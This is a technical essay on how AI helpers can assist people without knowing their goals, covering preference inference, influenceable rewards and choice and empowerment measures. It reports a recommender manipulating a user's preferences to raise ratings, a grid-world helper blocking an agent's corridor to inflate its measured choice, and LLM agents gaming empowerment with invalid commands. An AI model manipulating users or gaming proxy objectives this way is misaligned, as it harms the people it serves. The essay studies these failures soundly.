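No reward function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A helper that assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer one, and it may be badly wrong. Suppose the person is offered two drinks at a time and chooses according to these preferences 90% of the time. By symmetry, the reward function that best fits their choices gives all three drinks the same value, which predicts that every choice is a coin toss. The helper would conclude that the person doesn't care what they drink, even though they have a strong preference between any two drinks.

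Wording can reverse a choice too. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities were identical. *On choice inconsistency* (Oliver, 2024) discusses people who choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely prize when they value the two bets separately. These effects make it harder to resolve a contradiction by asking the person, since the answer may depend on how the question is asked.

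The runner makes a plan and then doesn't carry it out. Suppose they count anything in the future at half its value, a simple version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting. The run takes effort worth −6 and brings a benefit of 10 later in the day. The evening before, both lie in the future, so the run is worth −3 + 5 = 2, and the runner sets the alarm. In the morning the effort counts in full, so the run is worth −6 + 5 = −1, and the runner stays in bed. With the ordinary discount factor γ, the passage of time alone would not have reversed the ranking.

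A helper could use this model to recover the −6 and the 10. It would then have to decide whether the halving is a mistake, in which case it should perhaps make the runner get up, or part of what the runner wants. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the runner's behaviour isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### What a clear-headed person would want

Many economists reply that the helper should work out the person's informed preferences despite the contradictory choices. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, defines these as the preferences people would have without limitations of information, cognitive ability or self-control. Some economists call them purified preferences. On this view, the helper might follow the runner's evening plan rather than the decision made half asleep.

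Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden objected in 2016 that this reply treats people as if they had a rational agent inside them, whose consistent preferences get distorted before they act. Fumagalli quotes them as saying that "there is no known psychological foundation" for assuming that such preferences exist. If someone's preferences take shape only as they choose, removing the biases may leave no preference at all, rather than one that is hard to measure.

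Oliver, who shares the objection, gives the example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take fruit when it is at the front of the counter and cake when the cake is there. They may have no settled ranking of fruit and cake that would determine their choice if position had no effect on them. Position may also matter to them for good reasons, for example because food at the front seems fresher. Most of the people who gave inconsistent prices for bets did not want to change their answers after a researcher explained the inconsistency. If they had simply been confused, the explanation would probably have changed their minds.

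Reflection doesn't always reveal a better preference either. Smokers who say on reflection that they want to quit may be saying what they think an interviewer wants to hear, or forgetting what they enjoy about smoking. Many pensioners regret saving too little when they were young, but Oliver thinks it just as plausible that they have forgotten what they wanted then as that they failed to foresee what they would want now.

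Fumagalli answers that economists can specify the conditions under which a person's preferences count as informed without claiming that an inner agent, some part of the person, already has those preferences. He adds that people are rarely so inconsistent that economists can't reconstruct any of their preferences, and that economists have methods for doing this even when choices are circular. He accepts that the reconstruction typically depends on assumptions about what is good for people.

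This answer works best when the conditions are easy to specify. If someone grabs the wrong tin because the label faces the wall, it is fairly clear what they would have done after reading it. The answer works less well in the cafeteria, where some food has to be at the front and no arrangement is obviously neutral. A helper that picks an arrangement and calls what the customer then chooses their informed preference has made part of the decision for them.

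Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more modest test, which Oliver finds appealing for obvious mistakes. It counts a choice as a mistake only if the person clearly misunderstood the options or their consequences, and otherwise does not require choices to be consistent. Someone who thinks a box of bananas contains peaches and picks it over a box of apples has made such a mistake, as has the person at the unlocked cupboard who takes the wrong one of two similar items. A helper can correct both by saying what is in the box or the tin, without a theory of what a perfectly rational version of the person would want. But many contradictions remain under this test, including the circle of drinks. Sugden would stop using preferences as the standard and judge help by people's opportunities instead, a proposal discussed in a later section.

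### When the helper changes what the person wants

Inference methods usually assume that the helper discovers a person's preferences without changing them. Even in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' repeated game, preferences can change between rounds, but not because of what the helper does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they judge events, and the helper's action a can alter it. The transition probability becomes P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so each action may change both the state s and how the person judges it.

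In one example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one 100. His ratings total −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that maximises their sum over three or more steps will convert him. It can do this without misjudging his preferences at any step, because he really does enjoy the later ones.

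The obvious repair, going by what the person wanted at the start, can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his original wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would hate it (scored at −10 per step). The same rule would keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he had been one when the system first learned his preferences, even if he later began to have doubts.

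Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. None of them worked well in every case.

| Rule | Which preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Can reward the helper for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores what the person wanted before the helper influenced them |
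| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the helper | Gives up on helping people to develop better preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the helper must leave their development unaffected | May allow the helper to do almost nothing |
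| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, with no thought for later steps | Makes the helper less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The last rule allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the outcome at least as good as if the helper had done nothing. In symbols, EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π as judged by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the helper looks for one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. A single version can rule out every policy except inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction passes.

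Mathematics alone may not be able to pick the right rule. Carroll and colleagues note that exactly the same numbers as Bob's can fit a different story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a teacher's pupil might hate the first violin lesson and love all the later ones. To approve of the teacher and disapprove of the recommendation system, one has to judge how each brought about the change, and the rewards contain no information about that.

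Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. If so, the people whose goals are hardest to infer may also be the easiest to influence. Widening their options doesn't entirely avoid this influence, because people can come to like whatever options a helper makes available.

### How far AI assistants shape goals

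*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and AI systems shaped goals in 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. It treats a goal as a desired outcome, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan, plus a list of requirements that can be checked, such as a rest stop after lunch. The researchers' program, CoTrace, uses language models to find each requirement and trace who introduced it, changed it or influenced the other side to introduce it. The program was more than 90% accurate on samples the researchers checked by hand.

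The AI systems did 11–26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. They rarely set the overall aim but often supplied details. Chat assistants introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis, while agents that could act more independently introduced only 5%, 18% and 6%.

Kim and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played the user. When they encouraged the simulated user to be vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. A helper whose user has only a rough goal may therefore write most of the goal itself. This didn't obviously lead to better work, since the number of requirements introduced in a session barely correlated with the quality of the result.

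Ten people in a study planned a trip with an AI system and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. After seeing the analysis, they rated their own share of the execution an average of 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions and hardly changed on average, so the study doesn't show that people generally underestimate how much an AI system shapes their goals. Nine of the ten said they had noticed something new about the collaboration.

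None of this measures whether anyone's preferences changed. If an assistant adds a rest stop and the traveller accepts it, the traveller may have wanted one all along, may have started to want one, or may not have cared enough to object. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out what people wanted before the conversation and some time after it. The conversations involved older systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and newer ones may behave differently.

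### Is there a utility function to find?

In an assistance game, every candidate in Θ specifies a reward function. However unsure the helper is about which one is right, it is certain that one of them is. Its uncertainty about the goal, which is supposed to make it cautious, therefore doesn't include doubt about whether the person has a utility function (economists' name for a number attached to each outcome) at all. Adding more candidates doesn't introduce that doubt, because they are all utility functions too.

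In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) calls this assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, a helper that looks for the exact rate at which somebody trades mercy against justice will report a number even though no such rate exists.

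The best reply in defence of inference is that the helper can look for something less demanding than a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest several alternatives, including a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Someone choosing between a job abroad and a job near their parents may prefer neither, and an extra £100 a year for one of them might not change that. The jobs would then be unranked rather than equal in value, since the £100 should decide between two equal jobs.

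A helper could also give each option a range of values. If tea is worth between 0.6 and 0.9 to someone, coffee between 0.5 and 0.8 and juice between 0.1 and 0.3, then tea and coffee both beat juice, but neither beats the other. Or the helper could keep separate scores for several objectives, such as taste and health, and reject an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The helper can still apply Bayes' rule to such candidates if it has a model of how people choose when their preferences don't rank every pair of options.

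These methods deal with missing preferences better than with contradictory ones. A partial order can leave tea and coffee unranked, but it can't represent a circular preference among tea, coffee and juice. Spizzirri also objects that keeping several objectives only postpones weighing them. To act, the helper must still weigh them, choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a human, which he thinks is impractical on a large scale. With a single cupboard, the helper can easily rule out the juice, unlock the door and let the person choose between tea and coffee. But an assistant that makes thousands of small decisions a day can't leave them all to the person.

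Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use reward learning only for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything on one scale. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, where every correct block was worth one point, is an example. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the person's utility function with norms for what a good assistant does. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms.

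Carroll and colleagues give an example of how such norms might help. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. A norm might allow the assistant to place the order after reminding her of her earlier request, but forbid it from soothing her worries about her health just to get better ratings. People could agree on this norm without deciding which request reflects her true preferences. The assistant would still have to infer quite a lot from her words and behaviour, such as whether she has changed her mind or is only hungry.

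## Giving another agent more choice

A helper that doesn't infer a goal needs some other way to tell which of its actions are helpful. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer et al., ICLR 2022) proposes counting the states that the other agent can reach. Opening a door raises this count and standing in the doorway lowers it, whatever the other agent's goal is. The paper is one of the first full accounts of a helper that learns to widen another agent's options by watching it. Du and colleagues had trained a helper on a related measure, empowerment, in 2020.

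The helper observes how the other agent behaves and estimates how much choice, C(s), that agent has in each state. It then treats this number as its own reward and learns by trial and error to maximise

E[Σ_t γᵗ C(s_t)].

The formula does not refer to what the other agent wants. It sums over all future steps, so the helper may accept a little less choice for the other agent now in return for more later.

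### Three measures of choice

Let P_n(s′ | s) be the probability that somebody who starts in state s is in state s′ after n steps, given how they usually behave. The number n is the look-ahead. Discrete choice is the number of states that they have any chance of reaching:

DC_n(s) = the number of states s′ with P_n(s′ | s) > 0.

This is easy to understand but hard to compute in a large world, and impossible where positions vary continuously. It also treats a state that somebody reaches once in a million attempts like one they reach every time. Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account:

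EC_n(s) = −Σ_s′ P_n(s′ | s) log₂ P_n(s′ | s).

This is the entropy of the person's future state, in bits. It can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it when all reachable states are equally likely.

Immediate choice simplifies the calculation further by looking only one step ahead and assuming that each action leads to a different state. The variety of next states is then the variety of the person's actions:

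IC(s) = −Σ_a π_h(a | s) log₂ π_h(a | s).

A helper that has learned to predict the person's next action can compute this without simulating the future at all.

The four outcomes that matter at the cupboard are the person holding A, B, C or D. If the helper unlocks the door, the person can reach all four, so discrete choice is 4. Entropic choice is log₂ 4 = 2 bits if the person is equally likely to take any of them. If the helper fetches an item, only one outcome is left, so discrete choice is 1 and entropic choice is 0 bits. A helper that maximises choice therefore unlocks the cupboard.

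It would do so even after the person had taken two steps toward A, at which point an inferring helper would fetch A. The choice available is still 2 bits versus 0, and the calculation leaves out the effort of getting up to look.

Entropic choice has a less obvious problem, because P_n depends on the person's behaviour. The figure of 2 bits assumes the person is equally likely to take any of the four items. Suppose instead that they always want tea, take it 95% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three items. Their entropic choice is then only about 0.37 bits, although the same four items are within reach. If the helper peeled off the labels, the person would have to pick at random. Their entropic choice would rise to 2 bits, while their chance of getting tea would fall from 95% to 25%.

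Immediate choice shares this weakness. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions vary most when no action is better than any other, which happens both when everything they want is equally close and when everything they want is out of reach. Discrete choice avoids the problem because it stays at 4 with or without the labels, but that also means it doesn't reflect any harm done by removing them.

### Leaving out the helper's own movements

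Since a state includes the helper's own position, a helper rewarded for variety in future states could earn its reward by wandering about.

Suppose the person can reach two places and the helper wanders at random among eight, with all the possibilities equally likely. Their joint state has 4 bits of entropy, 1 from the person and 3 from the helper. If the helper instead stands still on a switch that opens a door, the person can reach four places, but the joint entropy is only 2 bits, all from the person. Wandering therefore scores higher on this measure than opening the door.

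Franzmeyer and colleagues remove this incentive by conditioning the estimate on what the helper does. If A stands for the helper's actions over the next n steps, the measure becomes

H(S_t+n | A, s_t) = H(S_t+n, A | s_t) − H(A | s_t),

where H is entropy and S_t+n is the state n steps from now. The second term subtracts the variety that comes from the helper's own actions. Wandering now scores 4 − 3 = 1 bit and opening the door scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits, so the helper opens the door.

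### Why more choice should help

Having more options is a generally useful subgoal because it makes most goals easier to achieve. So a helper who doesn't know a person's goal, and has no reason to think it is an exception, will probably help by widening that person's options.

Work on whether artificial agents would tend to seek power supports the first premise. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in certain environments. Suppose an agent comes to a fork with one drink on the left and three on the right, all equally far away, and can't turn back. There are 24 ways to assign four fixed, distinct values to the drinks. The best drink is on the right in 18 of them and on the left in 6, so going right is optimal three times as often as going left.

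Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of counting. They take any reward function and consider all its permutations, which are the ways of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the futures available on the right include a copy of those on the left, with the states relabelled, then going left can't be optimal for more of the permutations than going right. The theorem holds for every discount factor. It assumes that the agent acts optimally, that the world has a finite number of states, and that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking that side of the fork.

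One measure of an agent's power in a state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If the value of each item is a random number between 0 and 1, a single item is worth 1/2 on average, the better of two 2/3, the best of four 4/5, and the best of eight 8/9. A person who can choose from an open cupboard can therefore expect to get something better than a person who has to take whatever the helper hands over, as long as looking through the cupboard isn't too much trouble.

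With the same numbers, each doubling of the options adds one bit of choice but less value than the doubling before. Going from one item to two adds about 0.17 in value, from two to four about 0.13, and from four to eight about 0.09. If searching through eight items instead of four took extra effort worth 0.10, the person would be better off with four, but the helper would still prefer eight.

The theorem is about an agent choosing for itself, and Franzmeyer and colleagues apply the idea to somebody else's options. If the helper only adds options, and the person can ignore the new ones without losing anything and choose well among the rest, the person can't end up worse off whatever their goal is, so the theorem is hardly needed. The theorem matters when the helper has to exchange some options for others, for example when it can open only one of two doors. Opening the door with more behind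 it is then better for most of the permutations and worse for the others, since a person whose goal is behind the other door can't reach it.

### From most reward functions to most human goals

The argument depends on a claim about the goals people have, but the theorem counts every permutation of a reward function equally. If tea is on the left of the fork, and engine oil, brake fluid and antifreeze are on the right, going right is still optimal for 18 of the 24 permutations, even though nearly everyone who arrives thirsty should go left.

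Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice because, for example, designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function, not an arbitrary one. Human goals are even less random, since people have similar bodies, needs and habits, which make a few states valuable and most irrelevant.

How finely the designer describes the world also matters. If the description records which way a cup's handle points, one cup in four positions counts as four states, the same number as four different drinks. Some reward functions depend only on the handle's direction, and these count in the theorem like any others. A helper that maximised discrete choice under this description would be indifferent between offering somebody four drinks and one cup they could turn around.

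The premise is still plausible for much of ordinary life, since money, health and unlocked doors are useful for many things people actually want. But the evidence comes from knowledge of people rather than from counting permutations, and it supports widening particular options known to be useful more strongly than widening whichever options are most numerous.

Some very common goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues, who train helpers on a related measure, give the example of a couple who decide to have a child and then have far fewer places to go on holiday. The researchers don't want an assistant to obstruct such a decision.

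The second premise, that the helper has no reason to think this person is an exception, is reasonable at first but becomes weaker as the helper watches them. If someone goes left at the fork every morning, that is good evidence that they want what is there. A helper that maximises discrete choice can keep treating the person as typical only because it doesn't use that evidence.

### The door and the dead end

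Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested the idea in small grid worlds, where they could calculate choice exactly. The agent receiving help was a program they had already trained to reach an apple. The helper was a second program with no information about the apple's value to the first.

In one world, a closed door separated the first agent from the apple. The door was open only while the helper stood on a switch. With a long look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there, and the first agent walked through to the apple. With a short look-ahead and a low discount factor, the helper did nothing useful, because opening a door has little effect on where an agent can be one step later unless that agent is already standing in front of it.

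In the other world, the door was always open and the apple lay at the closed end of a corridor. The other agent could reach the apple without help as long as nothing blocked the way. But a helper with a short look-ahead and a high discount factor stood at the entrance to the corridor and kept the other agent out.

In a simplified version, a room of nine cells, three by three, has a corridor of three more cells leading off the middle of one side. At each step, an agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring free cell. Once the agent reaches its apple at the end of the corridor, it has two options for its next step, because it can only stay or go back. If the helper blocks the entrance while the agent is in the room beside it, the agent has four options, because it can stay or move in three directions. A helper that looks one step ahead therefore counts four options if it blocks the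 entrance and two if it lets the agent reach its apple.

With a look-ahead of six steps, the comparison reverses. An agent anywhere in the room or the corridor can get to any of the twelve cells in that time, so being at the end of the corridor no longer looks like a restriction. Blocking the entrance reduces the number of reachable cells from twelve to nine. (These figures ignore the cell that the helper occupies when it stands somewhere else.)

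The look-ahead affects how the helper measures choice at a given moment, while the discount factor determines how much choice at later moments counts. A helper with a low discount factor has little reason to walk to the corridor and stand guard, since most of the gain comes later. A high discount factor makes the helper persistent, which is useful if it measures choice correctly but harmful otherwise.

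Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend combining a long look-ahead with a high discount factor, which worked in both worlds. However, they could recognise the blocked corridor as a failure because they knew where the apple was. A designer who didn't know what people wanted would find it harder to tell whether a helper was protecting someone's options or getting in their way. A longer look-ahead also doesn't help if the agent can't come back through the corridor. If the door to the room had locked behind the agent, the helper would have favoured keeping it out however far it looked ahead, even if the agent wanted only the apple, which would be paternalistic if a person did it to a friend.

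### Foraging

Exact calculation becomes impractical in larger worlds, because the helper would have to predict the distribution of states many steps ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for the next two experiments.

In the foraging game, two agents move around a grid with apples on it. To collect an apple, they must both stand next to it at the same time, so an agent with an uncooperative partner can't collect any. The agent receiving help had already learned to forage with a cooperative partner. Its new partner was a helper that received no reward for apples and learned only to increase the other agent's choice.

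The helper learned to cooperate without being told the purpose of the task. With this helper, the agent had 55.3% of the maximum choice and collected 94.3% of the maximum reward, compared with 19.1% and 4.0% without this training.

The agent's choice almost tripled, while its reward grew more than twentyfold. It collected nearly all the available reward with little more than half of the possible choice. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the helper pushed choice closer to the maximum. Immediate choice measures how varied the agent's next action is, so an agent with one obviously good move scores low. A helper that got better at raising the score might have to keep the agent out of such situations.

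The game also favours the method. The agent can do almost nothing that matters without a partner, so widening its options requires much the same behaviour as helping it forage.

### Tag

The last of the four experiments was a game of tag in a continuous space, in which an agent lost reward whenever its pursuers caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the pursuers and the agent, then added helpers that could get in the pursuers' way. They scored the helpers by how often the pursuers caught the agent.

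Some helpers learned from the fleeing agent's own reward, information that an option-widening helper doesn't have. Others learned only to increase the agent's immediate choice, and they protected the agent better.

This is surprising because the other helpers were trained on the same quantity that the experiment measured. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute it to a difference in how often the two rewards provide information. The fleeing agent's reward is sparse. It changes only when a pursuer catches the agent, and the helper must then work out which of its many earlier movements allowed the capture. Choice is a dense signal that changes at almost every step. An agent with a pursuer close behind has few good moves, so its next action is easy to predict and its immediate choice is low. When a helper gets between them, more directions become safe and the agent's immediate choice rises at once.

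If that explanation is right, the result reflects how well the helpers learned rather than what makes good help. No helper can reduce catches more than one that follows the best possible policy for reducing them, so the helpers trained on the agent's reward must have fallen short because they hadn't found that policy. More training or a better training signal might have closed the gap. For example, someone who knows that the agent wants to avoid being caught can reward a helper at every step based on the agent's distance from its nearest pursuer.

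In tag, the agent's goal is also nearly the same as having options, since an agent that wants to stay free more or less wants to be able to go wherever it likes. The result would be more convincing in a game like the dead end, where reaching the goal leaves the agent with few options.

The experiment does support the more practical conclusion that the other agent's range of options may be a useful training signal when success is rare or hard to observe, even if the designer knows the goal. That is a reason to measure options as a means of achieving goals.

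### From states to influence and goals

In all four experiments, the agent receiving help was a trained program with a fixed goal. The experiments therefore did not test help for an agent that is undecided, inconsistent or likely to change its goal, although these difficulties motivated the proposal. The programs were also able to use the options the helper opened up, whereas a person may not notice an open door, may take time to learn what is behind it, or may resent a companion who intercepts everyone who approaches.

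Later researchers have mostly replaced the measure. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes choice as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends on the states an agent reaches and not on the agent's actions. But a measure of states alone can't distinguish a person who decides where to go from one who is merely hard to predict. Suppose a driverless taxi takes its passenger to one of four places at random. The passenger's future state has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as for a passenger who tells the taxi which of the four to go to. Conditioning on the helper's actions doesn't correct this if the randomness comes from the taxi.

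One replacement measures how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Myers and colleagues train their helpers with a version of this called effective empowerment. Another counts goals instead of states. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures roughly how many goals a person can freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they can reason and how other people behave. Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching whichever they pick has log₂ k bits of power. An open cupboard with four items would again give someone 2 bits, but only if they never took the wrong item. Removing the labels would lower this number, whereas it raised entropic choice.

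## Empowerment: how much a person's actions affect what follows

A passenger who tells a taxi where to go and one who is driven to a random destination may have equally varied futures, but only the first passenger's actions affect where they end up. Empowerment measures that effect in bits.

### Mutual information

Let A be the person's action and S′ the state that follows. Before an observer knows the action, their uncertainty about what will follow is the entropy H(S′). Once they know the action, the uncertainty that remains is H(S′ | A). The reduction is called mutual information:

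I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

This is the average amount the observer learns about the outcome from the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first term as favouring diverse future states and the second as favouring actions with predictable results.

Suppose a passenger names each of four destinations equally often, so H(S′) is 2 bits. If the taxi always goes where the passenger asks, knowing the instruction removes all uncertainty about the destination, and the mutual information is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the taxi goes to a random destination regardless of the instruction, the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If the taxi goes to the right place with probability 0.7 and to each of the others with probability 0.1, about 1.36 bits of uncertainty remain. The passenger has about 0.64 bits of influence, less than a third of the maximum, even though they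 usually get where they want to go.

### Channel capacity

Mutual information depends on how somebody behaves as well as on their situation. A passenger who always asks for the station scores 0 bits even in an obedient taxi, because their destination was never in doubt. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, removed this dependence by taking the maximum over all the ways the agent could act:

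empowerment = max I(A₁, …, A_n; S_n),

where A₁ to A_n are the agent's next n actions, S_n is what follows them, and the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to sequences of actions. In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a channel, meaning the most information that a received signal can carry about the signal sent. Here the actions are the signal sent and the later state is the signal received.

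At the unlocked cupboard, the person has four actions, each with a different, certain outcome, since reaching for an item means getting it. Choosing each action equally often gives 2 bits, the most that four outcomes allow. If the cupboard is locked, all four actions leave the person in front of a closed door, so empowerment is 0 bits.

Suppose the unlocked cupboard instead holds one tin of tea and three identical cartons of juice. Someone who took each of the four equally often would have 0.81 bits of influence over which drink they got. Someone who took the tea half the time would have 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. Extra actions therefore add nothing to empowerment unless they have different results. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control over the world.

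They wrote "perceived" because their definition uses what the agent's sensors register. In their example, an agent on an open grid can stay where it is or move in four directions. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. A fixed box nearby lowers its empowerment slightly by blocking some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. If the agent can't sense the box, being able to push it doesn't increase empowerment.

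When chance plays no part and only the person's actions matter, empowerment is the logarithm of discrete choice. The two measures differ when something else determines which of the reachable states occurs. Suppose a helper unlocks the cupboard but secretly shuffles the items each time the person reaches in. The person can still get any of the four items, so discrete choice is 4 and entropic choice is 2 bits. Empowerment is 0, because each item has probability 0.25 wherever the person reaches. A helper therefore has a reason to behave predictably if it maximises the person's empowerment, but not if it maximises their choice.

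### Effective empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as something for an agent to seek for itself. Du and colleagues, who applied it to helping another agent, used a rough estimate based on random behaviour. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues replaced the maximum with the influence that the person has when behaving as they normally do. They call this effective empowerment:

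E(π_h, π_r) = E[Σ_t γᵗ I(a_h,t ; s⁺ | s_t)].

Here a_h,t is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. The probability that s⁺ is k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 the average is nine steps. Because the formula sums over t, a helper may act now to make the person's actions matter more later.

The main reason for using actual behaviour is practical, since a helper can record what somebody does but has no recordings of the strange behaviour that would maximise their influence. Myers and colleagues also want the helper to support what people actually do. A piano in the living room increases everybody's capacity to affect the world, but it increases effective empowerment only for people who play it.

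Effective empowerment can't exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of acting, including how the person actually acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two in 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Each simulated person wanted one of the five outcomes, with all five equally likely to be the one wanted, and always took the best action for it. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and effective empowerment averaged 0.497 bits, or 85% of capacity.

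That calculation averages over people with different goals, but effective empowerment can be very low for a single person whose goal never changes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that somebody who always takes the same action for a known goal generates no information, because the action was certain in advance. Someone who always gets the tea they want would therefore score 0 bits, the same as someone in front of a locked door.

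Peeling off the labels therefore raises the tea drinker's effective empowerment if the items stay in fixed places, just as it raised their entropic choice, because each place still leads to a definite item. If the helper averages over many people who want different items, effective empowerment is 2 bits with or without labels, and so is capacity. None of these versions reflects the harm of removing the labels, because they measure whether actions determine results, not whether the person knows which action leads to which result.

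### Estimating influence from experience

Computing effective empowerment directly would require the probability of every future state, which is impractical when the state is an image of a kitchen. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to recognise which future state followed which moment, a method they call Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR).

One network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers, φ(s, a_r, a_h). A second does the same without the person's action, giving φ′(s, a_r). A third turns a later state into a list of the same length, ψ(s⁺). The score for a moment and a later state is the dot product φ · ψ, or φ′ · ψ when the person's action is left out. The networks train on batches of moments and later states, learning to score each moment high with the state that followed it and low with the others.

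After enough training, and apart from constants that don't affect what the helper should do, the scores approach

φ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_r, a_h) / P(s⁺)] and φ′ · ψ = log [P(s⁺ | s, a_r) / P(s⁺)].

Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the later state, and leaves the logarithm of how much more probable the person's action made that state. The helper receives this difference as its reward and learns by trial and error to increase it.

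Suppose someone at the unlocked cupboard reaches for A and gets it. If people take all four items equally often, the probability of ending up with A was 0.25 before the reach and 1 after, so the helper's reward is log₂ (1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. If the cupboard is locked, reaching for A changes nothing and the reward is 0. The helper doesn't need to know whether the person wanted A, but it must see the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues list this requirement as one of the method's main limitations.

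### From influence to reward

Myers and colleagues proved a link between effective empowerment and reward for people who are Boltzmann-rational with reliability β. Let J be the reward that people obtain on average over all the reward functions they might have. Then, when γ is close enough to 1,

√E ≤ (β / e) J, or equivalently J ≥ (e / β) √E,

where e is about 2.718 and information is measured with natural logarithms. If β is 2 and the helper raises effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09, the guaranteed minimum for J rises from 0.27 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1. Actual reward may be well above the minimum in both cases, so it could still fall while the minimum rises.

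The proof depends on what actions reveal about goals. Over a long enough period, the present state and action stop having any direct effect on the eventual state. An observer can then learn about the distant future from the action only by learning what the person wants and will keep pursuing, so the action can't carry more information about that future than about the person's reward function. A Boltzmann-rational person reveals little about their reward function when little is at stake, because all their actions are about equally probable. So if their actions are informative, the person must have something substantial to gain.

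The theorem also assumes that every state can eventually be reached, which in effect rules out irreversible events such as finishing the last of the tea. It further assumes that people's reward functions are spread uniformly over the states, so no state is more likely to be valuable than any other.

Human goals aren't spread like that. Myers and colleagues say the argument can work for other distributions, but only with a correction term that gives more weight to the states people are more likely to want. A designer would then need to know which goals are common, though not which one this person has.

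Without the correction, the helper can increase the wrong kind of influence. Suppose it can open either a door to tea or a door to engine oil, brake fluid and antifreeze. Someone thirsty will go straight to the tea if they can, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits. Behind the other door, they might pick up the three bottles at random while looking for a drink, so their effective empowerment over what they are holding is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The helper would score higher by opening the second door. Even when goals are uniform, the theorem concerns an average over people, so a helper could satisfy it while making someone with a particular goal worse off.

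*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examined whether influence goes with success in AI agents that browse websites and use software tools. These agents were acting for themselves, with no helper. On three of four kinds of website, the agents' effective empowerment closely tracked the reward they earned, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On shopping sites there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficult part was reasoning about prices.

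In a customer-service test, effective empowerment correlated with reward at 0.71, while the variety of states visited correlated with reward at −0.71 because better models used fewer different commands. This is good evidence for measuring influence rather than variety. But in the retail half of the test, where the models passed only 3–7% of the tasks, the weakest models had the highest empowerment. They invented invalid commands that each produced a different error message, so their actions affected what happened next without helping with the task.

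### Grids and kitchens

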